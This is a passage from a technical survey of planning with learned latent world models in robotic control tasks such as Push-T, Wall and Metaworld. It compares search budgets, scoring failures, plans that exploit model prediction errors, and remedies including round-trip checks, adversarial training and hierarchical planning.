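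A five-step rollout cannot reach a target twenty steps away, so the score favors whichever actions get closest within five steps. Those may be the wrong actions if, for example, a gripper has to move away from the target to get into position before it can grasp an object. In a drawer-closing task, about 75% of random action sequences scored better under the learned model than the expert's sequence did. Even a planner that found the best-scoring sequence would not have chosen the expert's actions.

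The candidates' scores also became hard to tell apart as the target moved further ahead. On one task, the gap between the average and best scores among random candidates fell from 40% of the average at five steps ahead to 3% at twenty.

Alrasheed and colleagues made the search ten times larger on three tasks that the learned planner always failed, and it still failed all 60 episodes. Looking further ahead was more effective. On eight tasks with the simulator as the model, extending the rollout from five steps to twenty raised success from 3.8% to 46.3%, even though the planner had to cut its candidates from 100 per round to 25 to keep the amount of computation the same. The longer rollout made the planner's objective more informative, which more than made up for the much weaker search.

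Some of the remaining failures may be search failures, because the standard planner scored only 300 candidates per decision. But with the cost and horizon fixed, failures from lack of guidance are model errors under Yin and colleagues' definition, even though the predictions are perfect.

Jia and colleagues ran into the same problem in the official version of Metaworld, where the goal is 100 simulator steps away but the planner looks only 30 steps ahead. The expert's first 30 actions did not have a lower predicted cost than CEM's candidates in any of 44 failures.

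Planning with a latent cost can also fail in a much simpler setting when reaching the goal requires a detour. Vesessook and Yang tested a version of TwoRoom with a distant door in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*. The best planner that relied on a latent cost succeeded 26.5% of the time, while planners with intermediate waypoints succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time.

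On the standard Push-T and TwoRoom tasks, the problem was simpler. The planner scored the last state of its plan, although it replanned before reaching that state. Scoring the state at the end of the part it executed instead fixed planning on both tasks.

### Small and large search budgets

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, varied the budget of CEM while keeping the model and cost fixed. The small search scored 320 candidates in five rounds, and the released one scored 9,000 in thirty. The planner planned once and executed the result. The researchers then executed every candidate from the final round as well, to find out what the search had to choose from. With a JEPA-WM model and 144 episodes per task, the success rates were:

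| Task | Candidates scored | Executed plan | At least one final candidate | Lowest-cost final candidate | Random final candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 320 | 12.5% | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Push-T | 9,000 | 67.4% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Wall | 320 | 27.1% | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
| Wall | 9,000 | 73.6% | 84.0% | 74.3% | 71.7% |
| PointMaze | 320 | 61.8% | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
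| PointMaze | 9,000 | 77.1% | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |

On Push-T and Wall, the small search failed mostly because none of its candidate plans worked. On PointMaze, at least one candidate nearly always worked, but in more than a third of those episodes the model assigned the lowest cost to a plan that failed.

After the large search, the lowest-cost candidate was hardly more likely to succeed than a random one of the final candidates. By then CEM had narrowed its proposal distribution, and in most episodes the final candidates either all succeeded or all failed. The model's scores had mattered in the earlier rounds, when they determined where CEM searched.

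Replanning can substitute for a large search on some tasks. Six small searches, one after each executed part of the plan, evaluated 1,920 candidates in total. They achieved 89.6% on PointMaze, better than one large search, but only 36.1% on Push-T, about half the large search's result. A bad push may leave the block somewhere hard to recover from, whereas a ball in a maze can usually turn around.

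Zhang and Li also tested whether perfect predictions would improve the choice among the small search's final candidates. They measured the regret of the lowest-cost candidate on a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than chance. Scoring each candidate by the state it actually reached, instead of the predicted state, lowered regret from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T. Latent distance evidently predicts poorly which of several similar pushes will meet the Push-T success test.

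Even the large search had no working plan among its final candidates in 31% of Push-T episodes. CEM may have missed a plan that the cost function would have ranked first, or the cost function may have led it away from the working plans.

### Checking a known solution

Jia and colleagues used tasks with a known solution to distinguish search failures from scoring failures. After each failure, they compared the known solution's predicted cost with the lowest predicted cost among the candidates CEM had tried. If the known solution's cost was lower, they called the failure a search failure, because the planner would have ranked that solution first if CEM had tried it. Otherwise they called it a scoring failure.

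| Task | World model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, development tasks | DINO-WM | 20 | 17 |
| Push-T, official episodes | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| Push-T, official episodes | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| Robocasa | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| Robocasa | V-JEPA 2-AC | 10 | 0 |

These Metaworld tasks were short ones that a plan could complete within its horizon, so the distant-goal problem does not explain the zeros.

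The researchers ran 900 saved candidates in the simulator for each Push-T development task. Choosing the best candidate each time would have turned only 3 of the 20 failures into successes. These were the same three that the test had labeled as scoring failures, which supports the labels.

On Metaworld, a set of 30 recorded action sequences included at least one that worked for 95% of tasks. DINO-WM picked a sequence that worked for 50% of tasks, and a random pick would have worked for 45%. Selecting with the same cost, but computed on the real outcomes, gave a sequence that worked for about 80%.

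A search failure means the planner missed a plan it would have ranked first, but a larger search might miss that plan too. A scoring failure doesn't rule out another working plan with an even lower predicted cost. However, when Jia and colleagues repeated the test with other successful plans as the reference, the label stayed the same for all 20 Push-T failures and for 49 of the 50 Metaworld failures.

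About 84% of the Push-T failures in the table are search failures, which is compatible with Yin and colleagues' lower bound of 34% for Push-T. Their bound includes only failures that one particular planner avoided within the budget. The table's figure relies on known solutions, which show that a better-scoring plan exists even if no planner could find it with 9,000 rollouts. The studies also differ in how often the planner replans.

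On Push-T, changing which plans the planner considered helped more than increasing their number. Sampling four times as many plans raised DINO-WM's successes on the official episodes from 62 to 70 out of 96. Adding 100 recorded action sequences to CEM's final candidates raised them to 78, with about 1% more model evaluations, and every episode that had succeeded before still succeeded. On Metaworld, the same addition changed almost nothing, because a recorded sequence rarely had the lowest cost under the model.

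The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. Jia and colleagues kept Push-T and the planner the same but stored DINO-WM's predictor at lower precision. On 32 development tasks, scoring failures made up 22% of CEM's failures at full precision, 80% with 6-bit numbers and 100% with 3-bit numbers. Doubling the distance to the goal also turned half of DINO-WM's Push-T failures into scoring failures.

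### Where the shortfall is large

Planners fall well short of the best available plan on Push-T, Wall, TwoRoom and Cube. They often miss working plans that would have ranked first under their own cost function. On Metaworld and Robocasa, CEM already finds plans with a predicted cost at or below that of a working solution, so getting closer to the minimum would not fix the cause of the failures. On PointMaze, better search, better selection among candidates and replanning all help.

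Even a known solution does not always have the lowest cost under the model. When Jia and colleagues started CEM from recorded action sequences in one Push-T episode, it found a plan with a lower predicted cost than the known solution. That plan left the block 3.6 units from its goal on a 512-unit canvas, while the ordinary search left it 75 units away.

Some of the measured shortfall also comes from the settings the developers released. Yin and colleagues removed more than half of the failures without extra rollouts, so the original failure rate is a poor measure of how well CEM could search the same model.

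Longer tasks would enlarge the search space but also make predictions and cost estimates for distant goals less reliable, so the share of failures due to search could rise or fall. The tests also score only success at an assigned goal, so they show how often planners miss useful plans but not how often a weak search would miss a plan that reaches the goal and does damage along the way.

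## When more search makes the executed plan worse

A planner can stop well before it finds the lowest predicted cost and still return a plan that works only in the model. On some tasks, its plans fail more often the longer it searches.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li ran CEM with its usual 300 candidates per round. After every round, they took the plan that CEM would have returned, executed all of it from the starting state without replanning, and checked whether it reached the goal. They used 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM, and 200 problems each from Cube and TwoRoom with LeWM. The success rates were:

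| Task | Best round | After 30 rounds | After 60 rounds | 30 rounds of 900 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 28% | 45% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 64% | 59% |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 75% | 76% |

On Wall, success peaked after 11 rounds. The true cost then began to rise, while the predicted cost kept falling. On the other two tasks, success dropped by only a few percentage points, and the larger searches brought no significant gain.

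The Wall plans began to get worse when CEM had scored 3,300 candidates. The predicted cost was still falling at that point, so CEM was choosing overrated plans before it had reached the minimum.

Later in the search, a plan with a low predicted cost is more likely to be one the model overrates. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. On Wall, after 10 rounds, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. After 20 rounds, only 44% did, so CEM was choosing mostly on the model's errors. One likely reason is that the later candidates are much more alike, so small errors are enough to change their ranking.

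### How often planners lose a working plan

An adversarial plan is one that the model predicts will reach the goal and that fails when executed. Tian and colleagues define a planner's adversarial rate as

$$\frac{\text{problems solved after some round but failed after the last}}{\text{problems solved after some round}}.$$

On Wall, CEM had a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems at some point, and its final plan failed on 64 of those, a rate of 52%. The full set of thirteen combinations also includes MPPI, for which the researchers executed the mean plan:

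| Task | World model | Adversarial rate of CEM (problems lost, of those solved) | Adversarial rate of MPPI (problems lost, of those solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher | LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | not tested |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
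| Push-T | LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | not tested |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | not tested |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | not tested |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | not tested |

Seven combinations lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The losses depended heavily on the task. With DINO-WM, CEM lost half of its Wall solutions and none of its Push-T or PointMaze solutions.

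The rate probably overstates the damage somewhat. A planner gets 30 chances to solve each problem, and a plan that barely passes the success test after one round may fail after the next without being much worse. On Cube, for example, the rate is 16%, but success after the last round is only four percentage points below its peak.

Failing plans are hard to detect from the model's output. Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores could separate failing plans from working ones among problems CEM had already solved. For each score, they measured how often a random failing plan was rated more suspicious than a random working one, where guessing gives 50%. The result for predicted cost was 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube. Scores that measure how unusual a predicted state is did little better, with a maximum of 63%. For nearly all the adversarial plans, the predicted final state was as close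 to the training data as a real image would be.

Unusual actions were not a reliable sign of a failing plan either. Limiting every action to the range of the training data raised final success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside that range before the limit was applied. The failing plans there mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences whose results the model mispredicted.

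### The mislabeled Wall data

Much of the decline on Wall comes from a mistake in the training data. In the recordings, one unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but only one unit in the stored positions, which the model also learns from. The model therefore predicts only half the position change an action causes. If the planner used predicted position alone, a plan meant to move the agent 10 units would move it 20. CEM's adversarial plans used actions that were too large in this way.

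Tian and colleagues trained the model further on positions they had corrected with the simulator. The adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and the final plan's success rate rose from 39% to 82%. Reading the correct positions from the images worked about equally well, with an adversarial rate of 3% and a success rate of 85%. On a set of 50 problems, the same training reached 84% success with corrected labels but only 42% with the original labels, so the extra training alone was not responsible for the improvement.

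The steep decline on Wall is therefore a poor guide to how quickly plans usually deteriorate. It does show that a search of a few thousand rollouts can exploit a flaw that developers have missed, since the model's validation loss looked normal. The Wall labels also can't explain the high rates on Cube and Reacher.

Lower prediction error does not necessarily make a model harder to exploit. Re-estimating some normalization statistics in the TwoRoom model reduced its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

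### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues also propose a remedy that leaves the world model unchanged. They train a small network to estimate the actions that led from one latent state to the next. During planning, this network estimates the actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes a plan when its actions differ from the estimates. They call this a round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

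The network cannot recover every action, because many blocks of five actions lead to the same predicted state. In TwoRoom, five steps of length 1 take the agent about as far as one step of length 5 followed by four pauses. A network that estimated the sum of the actions in a TwoRoom block explained 96% of the sum's variance. One that estimated the individual actions did no better than always guessing their average, so the check compares only the sums.

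If $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in block $t$ and $g$ is the network's estimate of it, the mismatch for a plan with $H$ blocks is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left\lVert g(\hat z_{t-1}, \hat z_t) - s(a_t) \right\rVert^2,$$

and the planner minimizes $c(a) + \lambda\, r(a)$ instead of $c(a)$. It resets $\lambda$ in every round according to how widely the costs and mismatches vary among the candidates. Suppose the model gives a working plan a cost of 0.3 and an adversarial plan a cost of 0.1. The planner then ranks the working plan first only if the adversarial plan's weighted mismatch is larger by more than 0.2.

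The check raised success in all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate, significantly in five. In the other six, it brought no significant gain and sometimes seemed to do harm. Some of the results, without replanning, were:

| World model, task and planner | Adversarial rate | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
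| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T, CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The network trains in minutes and increases planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%. On Wall, the check also beat the 61% reached by penalizing disagreement among five versions of the predictor.

Developers have to find out whether a planner needs the check by executing its plans after every round, in a simulator or another setting where a failed plan does no damage. The check also suits tasks in which the actions in a block simply add up, and the gain on Reacher may have been small because its joint torques don't.

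A wrong prediction can also pass the check if it is consistent with the actions. If the model predicted that the agent would walk through a solid wall at its normal speed, the network would estimate the right actions from the predicted states and the plan would get no penalty. The check doesn't make longer searches safe either. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of rounds on Wall, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%.

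### Why CEM can look robust

Agrawal and colleagues viewed CEM more favorably. In their PointMaze trials, gradient planning produced increasingly optimistic plans, while CEM's predicted costs were almost the same as the true costs.

The two sets of results agree where they overlap. When Tian and colleagues tested CEM on PointMaze, also with DINO-WM, it solved 50 problems and lost none. Their evidence against CEM comes from other tasks, and the largest effect comes from a model with a known flaw.

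On Wall, Agrawal and colleagues also ran CEM for 30 rounds, far past the point where single plans got worse, and still reached 82% success. But their planner replanned up to ten times and executed only the first step of each plan, so a plan that would fail as a whole could still begin with a useful step.

The protocol released with DINO-WM also hides the decline on Wall, where it stops each search after 10 rounds. Yin and colleagues used searches of that length on Wall, so their results there don't show what longer searches would have done. Under the same limit, Tian and colleagues found that CEM's first plan succeeded 54% of the time, and that a second plan raised success to 88%. The round-trip check raised success after one plan to 66%, but after two plans only to 89%.

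Replanning did not hide the problem everywhere. On Cube, CEM reached 70% with replanning, and the check raised this to 81%.

On Push-T, where adversarial rates are low, a better sampler still helps. Jia and colleagues modified CEM with the three changes used in iCEM, a variant designed to need fewer samples. Successes rose from 62 to 71 of 96 episodes with DINO-WM and from 68 to 78 with JEPA-WM. However, iCEM's plan had a lower predicted cost than CEM's lowest-cost final candidate in only 46 and 51 of those episodes, respectively, so finding plans with lower predicted cost can't explain the whole improvement.

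How a planner chooses its final plan matters too, as it did for the Nevergrad plans that left the training range on Push-T.

### Training a model on difficult inputs

Agrawal and colleagues tried to fix gradient planning by changing the model. Their adversarial training alters the recorded examples so that they become as hard as possible to predict:

1. Take a recorded latent state, the action that followed and the next latent state.
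2. Calculate which small changes to the state and the action would most increase the prediction error.
3. Make those changes, keeping each coordinate within a fixed limit.
4. Train the predictor to output the original next state anyway.

In symbols, the training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \max_{\delta_z,\, \delta_a} \left\lVert \mathrm{pred}_\theta(z_{t-1} + \delta_z,\; a_t + \delta_a) - z_t \right\rVert^2 \right],$$

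where $\theta$ stands for the predictor's weights and $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ for the changes. In practice, the researchers approximate the inner maximum with a single gradient step.

Because the target stays the same when the inputs are changed, the predictor learns to respond less sharply to small changes in them. This smooths the planning cost, so gradient descent has fewer misleading slopes to follow. The gap between predicted and true cost also shrank.

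They also tested a more obvious remedy, which they call online world modeling. They ran the gradient planner, executed its plans in the simulator, and trained the model on what actually happened. The results, all with replanning, were:

| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
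| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

On two further tasks, moving a rope and moving a pile of particles, adversarial training made gradient planning perform roughly as well as CEM. Gradient planning also used less than a tenth of CEM's computing time.

Online training did not help on Push-T or Wall and did not reduce the gap between predicted and true cost. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that showing the model more of the states its planner visits is not enough. But they trained for only one pass over the new data, so longer training might do better.

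These comparisons rest on 50 trials per task, and some of the differences are within the noise. The gradient planner also used a cost that counts intermediate states, while CEM, as described in the paper, scored only the final state. The gradient planner's large gains over its own results with the original model are more convincing than its small leads over CEM. The size of the changes to the latent states also has to be tuned, since very large changes made planning worse.

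### Ranking plans and improving them

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured how plans from different stages of a long gradient search perform when executed. They used a trained three-level H-JEPA model in AntMaze, a maze task with a four-legged robot. At 720 points where the planner was about to replan, they saved the simulator's state, ran the gradient search, and executed the plans it had produced after different numbers of steps.

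The true cost fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and to 22.8 after 30, then rose to 23.4 after 90. Optimism grew from 8.6 to 16.7 over the whole search. The predicted cost therefore fell by about 10 while the true cost fell by 1.9, so about 80% of the predicted improvement did not appear in the true cost.

Liu and colleagues then asked whether the same model could still tell good plans from bad ones. At each of 300 saved states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources: recorded actions from similar starting states in the training data, gradient plans from eight separate searches, and proposals from a network they had trained to suggest actions for a given state and goal.

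| Source of the plans | Rank correlation of predicted and true cost | Model picks the best of eight | True cost of the model's pick | Mean optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

A random pick would be the best of eight 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking helped with the recorded actions and the learned proposals but did not help with the results of its own planner's search.

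Ranking given plans is easier than improving them because a shared error cancels out. If two plans have true costs of 10 and 12 and the model underestimates both by 8, it predicts 2 and 4 and still ranks them correctly. With $c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$ as before, a gradient planner moves in the direction

$$-\nabla c(a) = -\nabla c_{\text{real}}(a) - \nabla \epsilon(a).$$

The first term lowers the true cost, and the second makes the model underestimate the cost by more. The second term can be large even when the error is tiny, because it depends on how fast the error changes from one action to the next. For instance, an error of $0.01 \sin(1000a)$ never changes the cost by more than 0.01, so it would rarely alter a ranking, but its slope reaches 10. If the slope of the true cost is 1, the combined slope has the wrong sign for almost half of all actions, and a gradient step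 from any of those goes the wrong way.

A gradient search can also reach far more plans than the eight recorded ones, so it can keep moving toward plans where the model's errors are largest. Choosing among the eight can exploit only the errors that affect them.

The test may exaggerate the contrast, because gradient search has already pushed all eight of its plans toward low predicted costs, which probably leaves less difference between them to rank. But that can't explain the optimism of 17.4. A good ranking also isn't enough for a good result. The model's picks among the recorded actions had a higher true cost than its picks among the gradient plans, because the recorded actions were not aimed at the current goal.

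Some models cannot rank plans even before a search begins. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) tested 64 action sequences, drawn from CEM's starting distribution, in each of 30 scenes. The rank correlation between the planner's cost and the simulator's was −0.02 for plain LeWM and 0.84 for a modified version. A poor plan from a model like plain LeWM is not evidence that search made a useful cost unreliable, because the cost was uninformative from the start.

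### Restarts and short searches

The gradient planner's failures in AntMaze also varied between runs. In three runs on the same 50 tasks, with the same model but different random starting actions, it solved 68%, 80% and 68%, an average of 72%. It solved 92% of the tasks at least once, and 48% in some runs but not others. With five times as many starting candidates at the planner's lowest level, the average was 70%.

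To achieve a 92% success rate by running the planner three times, someone would have to know which run to trust on each task. If each run had an independent 72% chance on every task, at least one of three runs would succeed on about 98% of tasks. The 92% does show that the model can support a solution to most of these tasks, and that whether the planner finds one often depends on luck in the search.

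The planner also chose impossible subgoals more often in failed runs. On the tasks whose outcome varied, 2.3% of the subgoals in failed runs corresponded to positions inside a wall, compared with 0.9% in successful runs.

Higher levels of a hierarchy may be especially easy to exploit. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra et al., 2026) found that CEM exploited the upper predictor of a two-level LeWM. The upper level plans with macro-actions, which are codes for whole stretches of movement. The predictor is trained only on codes computed from real movements, but CEM can try any code, including ones that match no movement the robot has made. The paper's main remedy keeps the search close to codes that real movements produce.

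Liu and colleagues' own planner uses the model mainly to compare plans. It draws a set of learned proposals, adjusts each with a few steps of gradient descent, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal, and executes the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Across three trained models, it solved 78.7% of AntMaze tasks with no gradient steps and 89.1% with five. The original gradient planner solved 67.6% and used 26 times as much computation as the five-step version.

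The best number of steps was small. On one model, with the number of proposals held fixed, the results over 150 episodes were:

| Gradient steps per proposal | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% |
| 2 | 94.7% |
| 10 | 91.3% |
| 20 | 90.7% |

The gain from the first two steps is fairly clear. The later decline is only six episodes, so it is weak evidence that longer refinement does harm, although it is consistent with the rise in optimism during the longer searches.

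### Earlier reports of exploitation

Researchers noticed the problem well before the current latent planners. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but these worked only in the model and not in the real game.

The model had a temperature setting that controlled how random its predictions were. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model and 193 in the real game, slightly less than an agent acting at random. At 1.15, it survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game, because the added randomness made the model's mistakes harder to exploit. This agent did not search when it acted, so optimization during training can exploit a model too, even when the policy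 has only 1,088 parameters.

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model, and suggests that more efficient optimizers are more likely to find plans that the model wrongly rates as good. In one test, the planner used a learned model of a chemical reactor to plan valve settings 30 hours ahead. After 10,000 gradient steps, the plan changed the settings abruptly, and the pressure in the simulated reactor went over its limit, which the model had not predicted.

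In another test, on a simulated two-legged runner, CEM earned an average reward of 10,955 with the same learned models, while the gradient optimizer Adam failed completely. Penalizing plans that looked unfamiliar raised CEM's reward to 12,967 and Adam's to 12,796. CEM's apparent advantage on this task thus came largely from avoiding the model's errors, since it disappeared when the penalty helped Adam avoid them too.

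Boney and colleagues noted that replanning can make exploitation worse. If each search starts from the previous plan, the optimization continues from one decision to the next, and the plan receives many more updates than the budget for a single decision.

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, found that a planner can exploit errors in a learned model even with a very small search. Their CEM planner ran a single round of 200 to 500 samples for each decision. When the task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup, it sometimes planned to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model usually predicted collisions correctly, but the planner found action sequences for which it did not. In another task, the planner found actions that the model predicted would leave a humanoid robot floating in midair.

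The planner overestimated its future reward at almost every time step with the learned humanoid model, but rarely when it used the real simulator as its model. Training models to predict further ahead kept reducing their prediction error, but past a certain point the planner's reward fell on some tasks. The humanoid planner also made 50 decisions per second, so if it reused its earlier plans, its search over a second or two was considerably larger than 500 samples.

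## What is making planners stronger

Planners with the usual settings fail on most distant goals. To improve them, researchers have refined the search algorithm, given it more computing time, let it plan in larger steps, and trained networks that supply good actions with little or no search. All of these changes can raise success rates, but only some bring a planner closer to the lowest predicted cost.

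### Searching over states as well as actions

A gradient planner backpropagates through the whole rollout, and the gradients can explode or vanish along the way. Agrawal and colleagues made the gradients more useful by retraining the world model. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, kept the same model but changed what the planner searches over.

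The GRASP planner starts by guessing the whole route as a straight line in latent space from the current state to the goal, with some noise added. These states are "virtual" because no actions lead to them yet. The planner then adjusts the states and actions together until each action leads from one virtual state to the next. The predictor can process all the steps in parallel, and no gradient has to pass through more than one step.

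Write $z_1, \dots, z_{H-1}$ for the virtual states, with $z_0$ as the current state and $z_H = z_g$ as the goal. GRASP lowers

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left\lVert \mathrm{pred}(\bar z_{t-1}, a_t) - z_t \right\rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left\lVert \mathrm{pred}(\bar z_{t-1}, a_t) - z_g \right\rVert^2 .$$

The first sum measures how far the route departs from the model's predictions. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, pulls every predicted state toward the goal. The planner treats the state under the bar as a constant when it computes gradients.

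GRASP ignores gradients with respect to the world model's input states because world models respond erratically to small changes in those states. When Psenka and colleagues very slightly altered states far from the goal, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal in one step without doing anything. A planner that followed these gradients would produce such states instead of a route. But no loss that ignores them can guarantee that its minima obey the model's dynamics. Every 100 optimization steps, GRASP therefore rolls out its current actions from the real starting state and improves them with ordinary gradient descent.

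GRASP also adds random noise to the virtual states after each step. A virtual state can temporarily pass through a wall, so the route can move from one side of an obstacle to the other.

On Push-T with a DINO-WM model, the planners had these success rates over 500 tasks per row:

| Actions in the plan | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP | Median time, CEM | Median time, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
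| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% | 35 s | 9 s |
| 50 | 30.2% | 37.6% | 43.4% | 96 s | 15 s |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% | 83 s | 49 s |
| 70 | 7.8% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 156 s | 80 s |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% | 132 s | 59 s |

The times cover successful runs only. CEM matched or beat GRASP on all the shorter tasks and was slightly ahead at 40 actions. Its success rate fell to 2.8% at 80 actions, where a plan has 160 unknowns. Poor settings are unlikely to explain the fall, because Psenka and colleagues tuned each planner separately for every horizon. GRASP's success rate declined more slowly, but it failed on about nine in ten tasks at 80 actions.

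Psenka and colleagues describe these rates as "task success under the learned world model". If a plan counted as successful whenever the model predicted success, the table measures only search, and adversarial plans would count as successes. Some failures could then be tasks that no plan solves in the model.

Noise contributed the least of GRASP's components. At 40 actions, removing it lowered success from 59.0% to 54.8%, and doubling it lowered success to 50.6%. Letting gradients flow through the states lowered success to 46.6%. Without the periodic rollouts, GRASP solved 1.6% of tasks, so it depends heavily on the method it improves upon.

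The advantage extends to other world models, but its size varies. *GRASP*, a conference poster by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, reports results with LeWM for goals 75 simulator steps away. GRASP reached 70% on Reacher, compared with 38% for CEM, but the gap on Cube was much smaller, at 68% compared with 64%. On Push-T, a version of GRASP that used CEM instead of gradient descent for the periodic improvement reached 46%, compared with 22% for CEM alone.

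### When a larger budget helps

The simplest way to strengthen a search is to give it more rollouts. This worked for ID-WM, a two-level planner introduced in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its upper level is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples. Here each sample is a state the agent could reach within 25 simulator steps. CEM searches over the noise for a chain of five such states that ends near the goal. A second CEM search, in an ordinary world model, then finds the actions that lead from one state to the next.

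Success rose as Zhou and colleagues gave CEM more samples at both levels. It was consistently higher when the planner also restricted the search by penalizing noise values more than two standard deviations from zero. Such values can make the diffusion model produce impossible transitions. The additional samples therefore helped in a search space that mostly contained reachable states.

A single-level planner gained much less from extra computing time. On Push-T with random goals, tripling the number of times it could replan raised success from 21% to 28%, while ID-WM reached 77%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the single-level planner suffered from accumulating prediction errors rather than too little search. The test doesn't fully support this, because it let the planner replan more often but didn't make each search larger. Most of these results come from models that receive the simulator's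 state directly. With images and random goals, ID-WM reached 26% and DINO-WM 0%.

In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) tested LeWM with twelve CEM settings, from 60 to 30,000 rollouts per decision. The best setting reached 90% on Push-T, but no setting exceeded 86% on TwoRoom, 76% on Reacher or 68% on Cube. Extra search was even less useful in Jia and colleagues' Metaworld tests, where CEM was already choosing plans that the model scored too highly.

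### Planning in larger steps

In Alrasheed and colleagues' tests with a perfect simulator, looking further ahead helped much more than searching harder. But in a learned model, a longer rollout accumulates more error and has more unknowns. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduces HWM, which reduces both problems by adding a second world model that takes larger steps.

During training, a network compresses the actions between two recorded states into a macro-action, which for a robot arm has four numbers. The upper model learns to predict the later state from the earlier one and the macro-action. HWM then plans as follows:

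1. CEM searches for a sequence of macro-actions whose predicted final state is closest to the encoded goal.
2. The first predicted state in that sequence becomes the subgoal.
3. A second CEM search, in the ordinary world model, looks for actions that reach the subgoal.
4. The robot executes the first of those actions, and both levels replan.

In symbols, with $l_1, \dots, l_H$ for the macro-actions, the two searches solve

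$$\min_{l_1, \dots, l_H} \left\lVert \mathrm{pred}^{(2)}(z_0, l_{1:H}) - z_g \right\rVert_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{a_1, \dots, a_h} \left\lVert \mathrm{pred}^{(1)}(z_0, a_{1:h}) - \tilde z_1 \right\rVert_1,$$

where $\tilde z_1$ is the subgoal. Both models use the same latent space, so the lower planner can measure its distance to the subgoal directly.

HWM stores the last 4,096 macro-actions from training to keep CEM away from macro-actions that match no real movement, the weakness described in *Mind the Gap*. CEM starts from their mean and spread, and in every round it clips each coordinate to the range between their 2nd and 98th percentiles. Clipping excludes extreme values but still allows unusual combinations of ordinary values. The adversarial plans that Tian and colleagues found on Cube were mostly such combinations, though they were made of individual actions rather than macro-actions.

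The hierarchy made the largest difference on tasks that require a detour or a long route:

| Task | Single-level planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, move a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot arm, move a box | 0% | 60% |
| Robot arm, open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Unfamiliar mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% |

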